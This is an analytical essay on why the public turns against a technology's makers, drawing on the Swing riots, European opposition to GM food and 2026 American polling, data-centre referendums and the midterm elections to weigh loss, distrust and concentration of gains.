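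Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, examined whether the machines had caused the riots. Other possible causes included a poor harvest, Irish immigration, strain on the system of poor relief, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. To locate the machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, such as a notice of a farm for sale with its thresher, and added machines from official farming surveys. They then matched these to riot records for 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

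That comparison alone can't establish a cause. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, and parishes with machines may have differed in some other way that made them riot. Caprettini and Voth needed something that changed the number of machines but had no other influence on unrest, so they used soil type. The early machines were worth using only for wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. British clay held water and was difficult to work, so farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter land. Parishes entirely on heavy clay therefore had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy clay.

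Heavy soil had no clear relationship with poor relief, population density, the share of people who worked in farming, or distance from the first riot. Parishes with heavy soil had also been no more or less restless than others in earlier decades. If they were calmer after 1830, the most likely reason is their shortage of threshing machines.

After accounting for other differences between parishes, going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil was associated with 0.034 fewer machines and 0.218 fewer riots per parish. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 riots per machine, or 6.6 after also allowing for regional differences. Comparing riots and machines directly, without using soil, gives only 0.35 to 0.39 riots per machine.

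The larger estimate, 6.4 riots per machine, is too high to take literally. Parishes had an average of 0.062 recorded machines, which at that rate would account for about 0.4 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that took place. The margin of error is wide, though, extending down to about 3 riots per machine. Newspapers also missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them, so each recorded machine represents several real ones. Caprettini and Voth have good evidence that machines were an important cause of the riots, but the number of riots per machine is much less certain.

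The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where labourers could look for other work, as in the more distant half. Machines went with many more riots in parishes where most of the land was enclosed than in those with little enclosure, which turned common land into private fields. Many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons, and where most of the land was enclosed they had nothing to fall back on. The soil method was too weak in these smaller samples, so Caprettini and Voth used plain comparisons and call the results suggestive.

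The labourers rioted at the risk of hanging, although Olson argued that large groups rarely act together for a shared benefit. They did meet the conditions he thought necessary, because villages were small enough for everyone to know who had joined in and each family's loss was enormous. Riots were also more frequent in densely populated parishes, which supports Oliver and Marwell's argument that larger groups can be more likely to act.

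The machines belonged to farmers in hundreds of places, and no giant company was involved. Most of the violence was aimed at those farmers and at the authorities, and little of it at the workshops that built the threshers. The modern equivalent would be anger at an insurance company that replaces its claims staff with AI, and that anger might never extend to an AI developer such as Anthropic. The riots were also an extreme case, as Caprettini and Voth point out. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the machines created no skilled jobs to replace it.

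### Genetically modified food and the missing benefit

Genetically modified (GM) crops are a better example of hostility to a technology's maker, since many Europeans came to hate Monsanto, a company based in St. Louis. GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered, for example to make the plants resist insects. When Monsanto and other multinationals brought them to Europe in the 1990s, scientists found no special danger in eating them, and the companies concluded that the public had misunderstood the risks.

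Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, thought that the companies had misunderstood the public. They used a 1999 survey from 17 European countries and sorted 4,524 people with an opinion by whether they saw risks, benefits, both or neither in GM food. Of these, 62% saw risks but no benefits, and only 17% of that group wanted to encourage GM food. Support was 52% among the 18% who saw both risks and benefits, 81% among those who saw only benefits, and 27% among the few who saw neither.

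Reassurance about safety did little for people who saw no point in GM food. It went with a rise in support from 17% to 27% among them, and from 52% to 81% among people who thought GM food useful. Europeans could see what farmers and seed companies got out of GM maize, but the shops were already full of good food. In the same survey, 69% of Americans called GM food useful, against 46% of Europeans. Gaskell and colleagues compared GM food with mobile phones, which people bought in growing numbers despite frequent stories about brain damage, because phones were useful and nobody had to have one. GM ingredients often had no label, so shoppers couldn't choose.

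The cause may run the other way, since people who dislike something tend to deny that it has benefits. Gaskell and colleagues accept that this is possible, but a comparison between uses of the same science makes their reading more plausible. Gaskell's earlier article on the survey, *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000), reported that among people with a settled view, opposition to GM food rose from 39% to 53% between 1996 and 1999. Opposition to GM medicines, such as insulin for diabetics, rose only from 9% to 13%, although large companies profited from the insulin too. A 2026 review, *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, finds the same split today.

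Distrust also mattered. In the 2004 analysis, people who thought that government, industry and shops were doing a bad job on biotechnology were less likely to see any benefit in GM food. Europe had just been through the mad cow crisis, during which officials had told people that beef was safe. Gaskell adds that governments were both promoting and regulating the biotechnology industry, which may have led people to think profit came before safety.

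Monsanto's own conduct made this worse. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* blames it for failing to engage with the public, and says the company's American origins made people think of industrial farming and fast food. BioWorld reported that, in a leaked survey for Monsanto, the share of Britons who thought GM food unacceptable had risen from 38% to 51% over eleven months in which the company spent a million pounds on a campaign to win them over.

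In 2013, organisers of the "March Against Monsanto" counted protests in 436 cities in 52 countries, according to Fox Business' *Monsanto Sows Seeds Of Protest*. The German broadcaster DW reported that activists claimed more than two million marchers, while news reports spoke of tens of thousands. Demonstrators accused Monsanto of seeking a monopoly on food and making farmers dependent on its seeds. Hawley and Warren make a similar complaint about the concentrated power of AI companies. But *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* notes that farmers readily adopt GM crops wherever they can buy them. It describes the crops as a "lightning-rod" for other worries about modern farming, including the growing influence of large corporations.

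Millions of shoppers, each with a tiny stake, overcame Olson's problem because they barely had to do anything. Greenpeace and other campaigners did the organising, and a shopper could join by buying a different product. A few supermarket chains were decisive. A small British one, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would use no GM ingredients, and its rivals followed for fear of losing customers. Europe soon had a moratorium on new GM crops.

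### Three hard cases

Apple is evidence that concentrated gains aren't enough to cause public hostility. It has been among the most profitable companies in the world for more than a decade, yet its customers are famously loyal. Its organised opponents are other businesses, such as Epic Games and Spotify, which object to the commission it takes on App Store sales. As Olson would predict, they are few, each has a lot of money at stake, and they can afford lawyers. A critic of AI could fairly reply that people forgive Apple's profits because they don't think Apple took anything from them. If so, the perceived loss causes the hostility, and concentration only makes it worse.

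Phone masts are a harder case for Juma. In the spring of 2020, people in Britain set fire to dozens of masts after a rumour spread that the new 5G mobile network caused Covid-19 or helped to spread it. The network operators had hardly begun to make money from 5G, and the masts had harmed nobody. Juma's theory is about perceived losses, so he could say that the arsonists believed they were protecting their health. But that doesn't explain why some people believed the rumour while most didn't. Distrust of government and large companies is the obvious candidate explanation. It doesn't take many people to burn a mast, so the fires are weak evidence about the general public.

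Suppose that in each of two countries, software replaces 500,000 customer service workers who earned $50,000 a year. In the first country, five large companies sell the software and make $2 billion a year each. In the second, a thousand small firms sell it and make $10 million a year each. In both countries, the workers lose $25 billion a year in wages and the sellers gain $10 billion. If concentration were the main cause of anger, people in the second country would be fairly calm.

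It probably wouldn't be. Half a million people would have lost just as much, and most would be just as frightened about the rent. But they would direct their blame differently. In the first country, most people could name the five companies and their chief executives, and a politician could build a career on attacking them. In the second, hardly anyone would have heard of the firms that made the technology, so the workers would more likely blame their old employers, the government or the technology itself.

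The two countries would also differ in what the opponents could achieve. A tax of one billion dollars a year would cost each of the five large companies 200 million and each small firm one million. The large companies would fight it much harder and find it easier to agree on how. They might also be able to buy influence over both parties, which would give people a new reason to distrust them. A tax on five companies would be easier to collect, but it may never pass. Concentration therefore gives the opposition both a better target and a stronger enemy, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

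The Swing riots are the closest real example of the second country, and they were very violent. Labourers could blame the local farmers who kept the machines in their barns, so they didn't need a famous firm to blame. This suggests that the number of owners matters less than whether the losers can see them, so a thousand software firms in distant office parks would be much safer from the people they harmed than a thousand farmers were.

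### Which of them does the work

Of the reasons people might turn against a technology's makers, loss has the strongest evidence. The riots followed the introduction of the machines and were worst where labourers had no other way to earn a living. The evidence for distrust is weaker because it comes mostly from surveys, which make it hard to tell whether people distrust a company because they dislike its product or the reverse. There is little evidence that concentration alone turns people against the makers. None of these studies compares places that suffered the same losses from a technology but differed in how many firms profited, and in the cases here people either resented something else as well or didn't mind the profits.

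Concentration could matter more than this suggests, because Juma counted power among the things people can lose. If a few AI companies come to decide what software a hospital uses, what a search returns and which candidates can afford to run, the concentration itself takes away some of people's control over their lives, even if their incomes rise. The Monsanto marchers seem to have felt a similar loss of control, and Hawley and Warren appeal to that feeling directly.

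The third premise should therefore hold unevenly for AI. Neighbours of a planned data centre stand to lose a lot, have a visible target and can object at council meetings, so they will probably organise first. Illustrators and translators who belong to professional associations might follow. Most users will probably dislike the companies but keep using their chatbots, as long as they find the chatbots useful and can refuse them. The GM case suggests that companies run a greater risk of backlash when they put AI into products that people can't avoid and didn't ask for.

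## How hostile the public is to AI companies, and why

American opinion in 2026 largely fits what Juma and Olson would lead us to expect, with widespread grumbling and organised opposition in a few places. It also lets us partly test the critics' second and third premises, that people think the gains from AI are unfair and dislike the firms for that reason. Americans clearly distrust the firms, but their reasons are harder to establish because polls usually let people choose only from a set list.

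### Worry about AI and distrust of its makers

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs.

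Concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports it at 37% in 2021, 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since, while the leading AI companies went from modest sales to tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. If the sight of a few firms getting rich were the main cause of the worry, concern should have kept rising with their revenue. Instead it rose when most people first heard of chatbots, before the firms had gained much.

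That question is about AI and not its makers. Pew asked about the companies separately in a survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The slightly greater distrust of the government suggests that some of the distrust is of large institutions in general. But people may distrust the government because they think the companies have bought it.

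Lack of confidence in AI companies is also a mild form of hostility to them. In the same survey, about half of adults said they used chatbots, and a quarter used them every day. Three in ten said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said they hurt it. Many Americans seem to use AI companies and complain about them, as they do with banks and airlines.

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed than in the United States. The same few companies sell AI around the world, and people in those countries have, if anything, more reason to resent the concentration of gains, because most of the profits go to Americans. Perhaps they have noticed it less or trust their own governments to handle AI. Either way, concentration alone can't explain why Americans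 are among the more worried.

### The reasons people give

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. They showed people statements by public figures without naming the speakers. One was Hawley's complaint, almost word for word, which described AI as "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and "operating to install a rich and powerful elite". Nationally, 44% of voters agreed with it.

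A statement by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must develop moral discernment did better, with 60%. Three statements in favour of AI did worse, including Sam Altman's about faster scientific progress, which got 38%, and one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI a moral obligation, which got 32%.

The 44% figure is a poor measure of how many people object to an elite. Hawley also claims in the statement that AI harms workers, threatens liberty and undermines America. The figure could be too high, since someone worried only about jobs might agree with the statement, or too low, since someone who dislikes billionaires might reject it if they think the other claims are overblown. In the same survey, 71% of voters called AI either concerning or a big threat, so at least 27% were worried about AI but did not endorse Hawley's account of it.

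Job loss is the most widespread fear, though many people worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In the institute's survey, 27% were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, 2% said it already had, and 47% were not worried at all. Pew asked about 20 years rather than two, which explains part of the difference.

Americans in Pew's February survey were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% a negative effect on themselves. About a quarter expected AI to be good for them and 16% expected it to be good for society, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). So some Americans think they will do better out of AI than the country will. That is close to believing that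 the gains will be uneven, but people can think it without believing that a few companies will take those gains. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that when people were asked directly whom AI helps and harms, their answers followed party lines.

Safety is another common reason, and here people do blame the companies. About 80% of voters in the institute's survey wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. When Toscano and Stone asked about particular cases, 70% favoured major penalties for a company whose chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 43% favoured them for one whose chatbot gave a student wrong answers. These people are angry about what the product does, and would presumably be just as angry if a charity had made it.

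Data centres draw different complaints. Alex Lundry, a pollster who tracked every local vote on data centres in November 2026, collected the evidence in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). In a national survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, ahead of harms from AI itself (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). OpenAI paid for that survey, but polls by others found similar concerns. In Texas, 76% of voters told the University of Houston that a new data centre nearby would raise their electricity bill. Data centres have raised charges only in some regions, so some of these people probably expect an increase that won't happen.

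In August 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 adults to explain their views of data centres in their own words. They reported in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28% mentioned harm to the environment and 15% mentioned harm to their quality of life, such as noise. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

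These answers do show resentment of the powerful, but much of it is directed at politicians. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centres themselves. A poll for the campaign group Tech Oversight, *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge*, found that most Americans were concerned about President Trump's closeness to companies such as Google and OpenAI. In Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, said that builders had received tax breaks while voters paid higher bills, so people felt "these guys worked the system".

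Huynh has a professional interest in that explanation, but it fits the polls better than Hawley's. People object to paying for someone else's profit and to having no say in it. Few of the reasons they give concern how many firms make the profit or how rich the founders are. So the second premise holds in a narrower form than the critics give it. Many Americans think they are getting a bad deal from AI, mostly because of costs they expect to bear, and the companies' wealth makes that deal look worse.

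### Who is hostile

Young Americans used to worry much less about AI than older ones, but the gap has nearly closed. In 2023, 61% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those under 30. By June 2026 the figures were 59% and 55%, so the gap had shrunk from 19 points to 4.

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
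| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

These are McClain and Park's figures for adults who felt more concerned than excited. The national average is flat, but concern among under-30s has risen by 16 points since 2024, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12 since 2023. Each age group is only part of the sample, so a change of a few points means little, but these changes are too large and steady to be noise.

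Young adults are the group whose hiring has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, and the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Their worry has grown along with their likely losses, as Juma would predict. Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain this, because in Pew's February survey adults under 50 were twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). Yet ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 40% of all adults.

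Worry about losing work to AI differs less by education than Hawley's picture of a K-shaped country would suggest. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, about one in five college-educated voters were fairly or very worried about losing their job to AI by 2028, or had already lost it, compared with 29% of all voters. Toscano and Stone think that skilled workers see AI as a tool while less-skilled workers expect it to replace them. That may be a reasonable guess about the past, but many of the occupations most exposed to language models, such as software development, usually require a degree. If the hiring data are a guide, some graduates should be more worried than they are.

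Where people live also matters less than one might expect. Exit polls found that majorities in cities, suburbs and the countryside opposed a data centre in their own community. The distance to the data centre matters much more. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres across the country, they split 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed data centres in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A quarter of these voters therefore oppose data centres near home without opposing them in general. They may well be hostile to a developer, but they are probably not hostile to the AI industry.

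None of this amounts to a social division. The generations have moved closer together, and majorities in every kind of place agree about local data centres. The parties differ more, but majorities of both Democrats (65%) and Republicans (53%) lack confidence in the companies.

### Voting on data centres

The first local referendum on data centres took place in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a Milwaukee suburb with a data centre project that Trump supported. Voters chose by about two to one to restrict future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*).

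In June, voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) in CP&DR, a newsletter for California planners. Residents complained of noise, air pollution and electricity rates. The developer had already withdrawn, and nobody formally campaigned against the ban. An industry group told the magazine Governing that the vote signalled the city was "closed for business".

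Dozens of places followed on November 3. Lundry counted 47 local measures in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio, and the side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46. About 260,000 people voted on them, and 73% chose restriction. The result depended on how close the question came to an actual building:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
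| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rules that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on a data centre that wants a tax break | 1 | 87% |

In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of farmland for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn all four rezonings. With no project left to stop, they were presumably also voting against the council or future developers.

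Supporters of restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centres, so the result may reflect dislike of red tape more than support for AI.

Sources disagree about how many votes on data centres the restrictive side won. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 measures, and the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia found that restriction won 40 of 41. The libertarian magazine Reason said restriction won all but two, but it published the afternoon after the vote. Its tally could have been wrong, because some places were still counting and a measure in Sprigg Township, Ohio, passed with only 53% of 627 ballots. A single defeat for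 restriction is better supported. The totals also depend on what counts as a data-centre measure. Lundry includes nine whose text never used the term, and Ballotpedia includes a Kansas vote on battery storage.

The ballot results are overwhelming, but the places that voted are not representative, because a measure reaches the ballot where people have already organised against a project or where local officials expect a popular vote. More than 100 million Americans vote in a typical midterm election, so fewer than one in 300 voted on data centres. National polls give a better idea of the whole country. Opposition to a local data centre was 70% in a Gallup poll in May, 65% in the Massachusetts survey in August and 76% in two of the November exit polls. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found a lower figure on November 23.

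Referendums also avoid Olson's problem, because marking one more box takes a voter only a few seconds. This is the main reason to expect more of them. Because voting takes so little effort, a vote of 80% is evidence that an opinion is widespread, but little evidence of how strongly people hold it.

### Were the midterms about AI?

The president's party usually loses seats in the midterm elections, held halfway through the four-year presidential term. In 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with Senate victories in Republican strongholds such as Texas, South Carolina and Iowa, and took at least five governorships from the Republicans. Many Democrats had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, ran advertisements that called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Gina Hinojosa beat the governor of Texas after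 promising to halt approvals of new data centres.

Several writers saw the election result as a revolt against the people who profit from AI. Mansoor (2026) wrote in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* that voters had fought back against "tech oligarchs". In *‘There Is One Fight’*, Koebler (2026) called the election a rejection of "AI-powered kleptocracy". Ball (2026) wrote in *The great American techlash* that the technology bosses who had backed Trump were bigger losers than Trump himself. This is the most confident form of the critics' argument, and if it is right, the concentration of AI's gains has already changed who governs the United States.

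Many voters said AI mattered to their vote for Congress, but more said so of several other issues. In NBC News's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial factor (23%) or a major factor (33%). Voters rated each issue separately, so they could call as many of them important as they liked. The share was 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. In the Associated Press's survey, about a quarter of voters called AI data centres crucial, well below the shares for corruption or the cost of living.

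Few people choose AI data centres when pollsters make them name one top issue. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% named data centres as the most important issue facing the country. In TrueDot's survey, which OpenAI paid for, 3% also named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, putting it 14th out of 15 issues.

TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps to reconcile these numbers. It randomly split its sample in half and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said that data centres had influenced them. The first question resembles the exit poll's, since both assume that the issue mattered. If NBC's 56% was inflated in the same proportion, the true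 figure would be about a third of voters, which is still a lot for an issue that hardly existed two years earlier.

People can say an issue influenced their vote even if it didn't change how they voted. CBS News found that 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. If each group made up a third of voters, which matches the overall figure of 76%, Republicans would account for more than a quarter of the opponents. Most Republicans still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and presumably so did some people who cared about the issue. Most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but Democrats were more likely to oppose them in the first place.

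Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "boosters" of AI on its own scorecard. That comparison is incomplete because it leaves out how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters. Republicans in Congress lean towards boosting data centres on average, so a random group of them would include many boosters. Only two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores. Newsweek puts the share at 60%, apparently by adding Darline Graham of South Carolina, who received $4.5 million of AI money and whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

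The industry's allies have a simpler explanation, which is that voters were rejecting Trump. "Let's not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate," said Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple helped to found (Landymore, 2026, *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*). He pointed out that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data-centre bans had won more often than those who supported them.

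He has an obvious interest in the matter, but there is a good deal to be said for his view. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters at the end of October, 60% disapproved of Trump's performance, 64% thought the country was on the wrong track and 46% called the economy poor. An unpopular president's party tends to lose midterms when the economy is weak, whether or not AI is an issue. Garofalo, who campaigns against subsidies to companies, agrees in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026) that high prices, the war and the usual midterm pattern all pointed to a Democratic victory, but adds that few people predicted one so large. Data centres could explain the unexpected part of the margin, but so could anything else the forecasters missed.

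Christian Britschgi answered the sceptics in Reason, under the headline "It Was a Data Center Election After All". He normally defends data centres, so he had no reason to exaggerate their unpopularity. Britschgi accepts that it would be silly to credit such a lopsided result to a single issue. But he notes that 3% of voters called data centres their top issue, when almost none would have in 2024. He adds that voters who named the cost of living were partly thinking of electricity bills, the main complaint about data centres. He also thinks it is no coincidence that Trump, almost the only national politician to praise data centres, led the losing side.

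Britschgi concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats had less to gain by attacking them. Some Republicans had done so. *Hated big tech* (2026), from the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, described a Republican candidate for Congress in Wyoming who called himself the state's only protector against "tech billionaires", and a candidate for governor of Wisconsin who filmed an advertisement beside a cow and promised to protect farms from data centres.

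A simpler explanation, which also weakens Kovacevich's evidence, is that candidates choose their message to suit their race. A Democrat who is comfortably ahead has no need to promise a ban, while one who is behind in a conservative state has more reason to try an issue that might win over Republicans, and will often lose anyway. Comparing their results therefore reveals little about whether the message worked. A proper test would have to compare similar districts that saw different advertisements, or randomly assign voters to see different messages.

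In January 2026, Toscano and Stone described to each voter a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI, and asked whether it would make them more or less likely to support that candidate. Candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harming children gained support among both parties' voters. Trump voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to speed up the construction of power plants for data centres, but those in the six mostly Republican states the survey studied closely were more negative. People's predictions of their own votes are unreliable, but because the positions were assigned at random, the differences in support between positions are probably real.

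Semafor's *The year tech started losing* argues that voters wanted candidates who would protect "jobs, homes, time" and had no patience with anyone who promised to transform their lives. On this view, voters see the data centre next to the subdivision and the chatbot at the office as the same kind of threat, and they want to keep what they have. This explanation fits the stated reasons better than a revolt against oligarchs or a vote against Trump. Lundry comes to a similar conclusion from the polling. He calls 2026 an affordability election in which data centres were the part that people could see and vote against, since they could not vote directly on the price of groceries.

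On the evidence so far, Trump and the cost of living probably explain most of the Democrats' victory, and data centres contributed to it by an amount nobody has measured well. The effect of data centres is much clearer in the local votes. Hostility to AI companies did become a backlash in 2026, leading to laws and referendums, but it was mostly directed at buildings, bills and the officials who had approved them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that the industry's super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Most Republicans who wanted no data centre nearby still voted for their party, although Trump had said in August that only communities that wished to be "backwards and poor" would refuse one.

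## How AI became a party issue in the United States

Anger at AI companies can divide the parties only if it is stronger in one of them. For several years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the gap had closed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited. By February 2026, Democrats were more distrustful than Republicans of both AI companies and the government's ability to regulate them.

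### Pew's record since 2021

All these figures come from surveys by Pew Research Center, which counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. The two questions about confidence appear in Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (GOP means the Republican Party).

| Share of party's supporters | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Who is more negative |
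|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | about 46% | 31% | Republicans by about 15 |
| | 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| | 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% | Republicans by 16 |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% | Democrats by 13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | Republicans by 1 |
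| | 2026 | 53% | 65% | Democrats by 12 |

In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in the companies, but Republicans' distrust fell by 7 points between those years while Democrats' rose by 6. The unchanged national average hid this new partisan gap, as in the imaginary country with 100 supporters in each party.

The parties moved apart only on the question about companies. They converged on general concern about AI. On the question about the government, they swapped places, and the gap between them was slightly smaller afterwards (13 points, down from 16).

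The swap happened because people trust the government more when their own party runs it. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in 2024, and Trump was president in 2026, so the swap could have happened without anyone changing their mind about AI. By March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans already told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. More Democrats, 54%, trusted the European Union to do so. CBS News has found a similar pattern, with most Democrats and independents doubting that government policy will ensure the proper use of AI, and Republicans divided.

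The partisan gap in distrust of the companies is harder to dismiss, because control of OpenAI and Google doesn't change with elections. Between 2024 and 2026, the companies' revenue multiplied, young people's hiring in exposed occupations fell further, and electricity charges rose in the PJM region. If the split came from these changes turning people against the companies, Republicans' distrust should have risen too, even if more slowly than Democrats', but it fell. No obvious burden of AI became lighter for Republicans in those two years, but their party's president had become the industry's champion.

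The cause of the change among Democrats is less clear. They may have reacted to Trump, but they may also have more to lose, because young adults and graduates lean Democratic and hold many of the jobs exposed to AI. Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president, so Trump can't have caused all of the increase.

Some of the change may also come from people changing parties rather than changing their minds, because Pew's published percentages can't separate the two. The percentages also show only that the split over the companies appeared sometime between 2024 and February 2026. McClain and Park's June 2026 update on general concern gave results by age but not by party.

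Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes the journalist Michael Scherer's account of how the parties traded places on technology. He puts the turning point at Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, when some of the industry's richest men sat behind the new president. Democrats had presented themselves as the party of the future since Al Gore, and Barack Obama announced his technology policy at Google's headquarters in 2007. Republicans, meanwhile, had complained about censorship and centralised power. Scherer thinks Trump's hostility to attempts to rein in AI then entrenched the new alignment.

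### How far apart the parties are

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think the government should do more to regulate AI, and the gap between the parties is about as wide as it was at the start of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). In June and July, the figures were 80% and 58% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, August 2026). In October, researchers at the University of Southern California put a similar question to 2,980 people, and 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government had done too little (Millman (2026), *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of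 AI*).

The gap was 24 points, then 22, then 18. The last figure comes from a different pollster, so the narrowing may not be real. But there is no sign that the parties moved further apart on regulation during a campaign in which many candidates talked about AI.

Specific rules seem to have support in both parties. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that in a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans said the government should formally review the most advanced models before their release. A few weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that relied on developers to act voluntarily, so most Republicans polled wanted more than their president had asked for.

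Opposition to data centres grew in both parties. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share who opposed one in their own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Of the 1,320 people in the summer survey, 1,241 had also answered in the spring, so the rise came mostly from people changing their minds. Republicans moved at least as far as Democrats, against the wishes of a president most of them supported. The gap between the parties was larger in the November exit polls, at 25 points, but those polls covered only people who voted, so it is unclear from them whether the campaign had pushed the parties apart.

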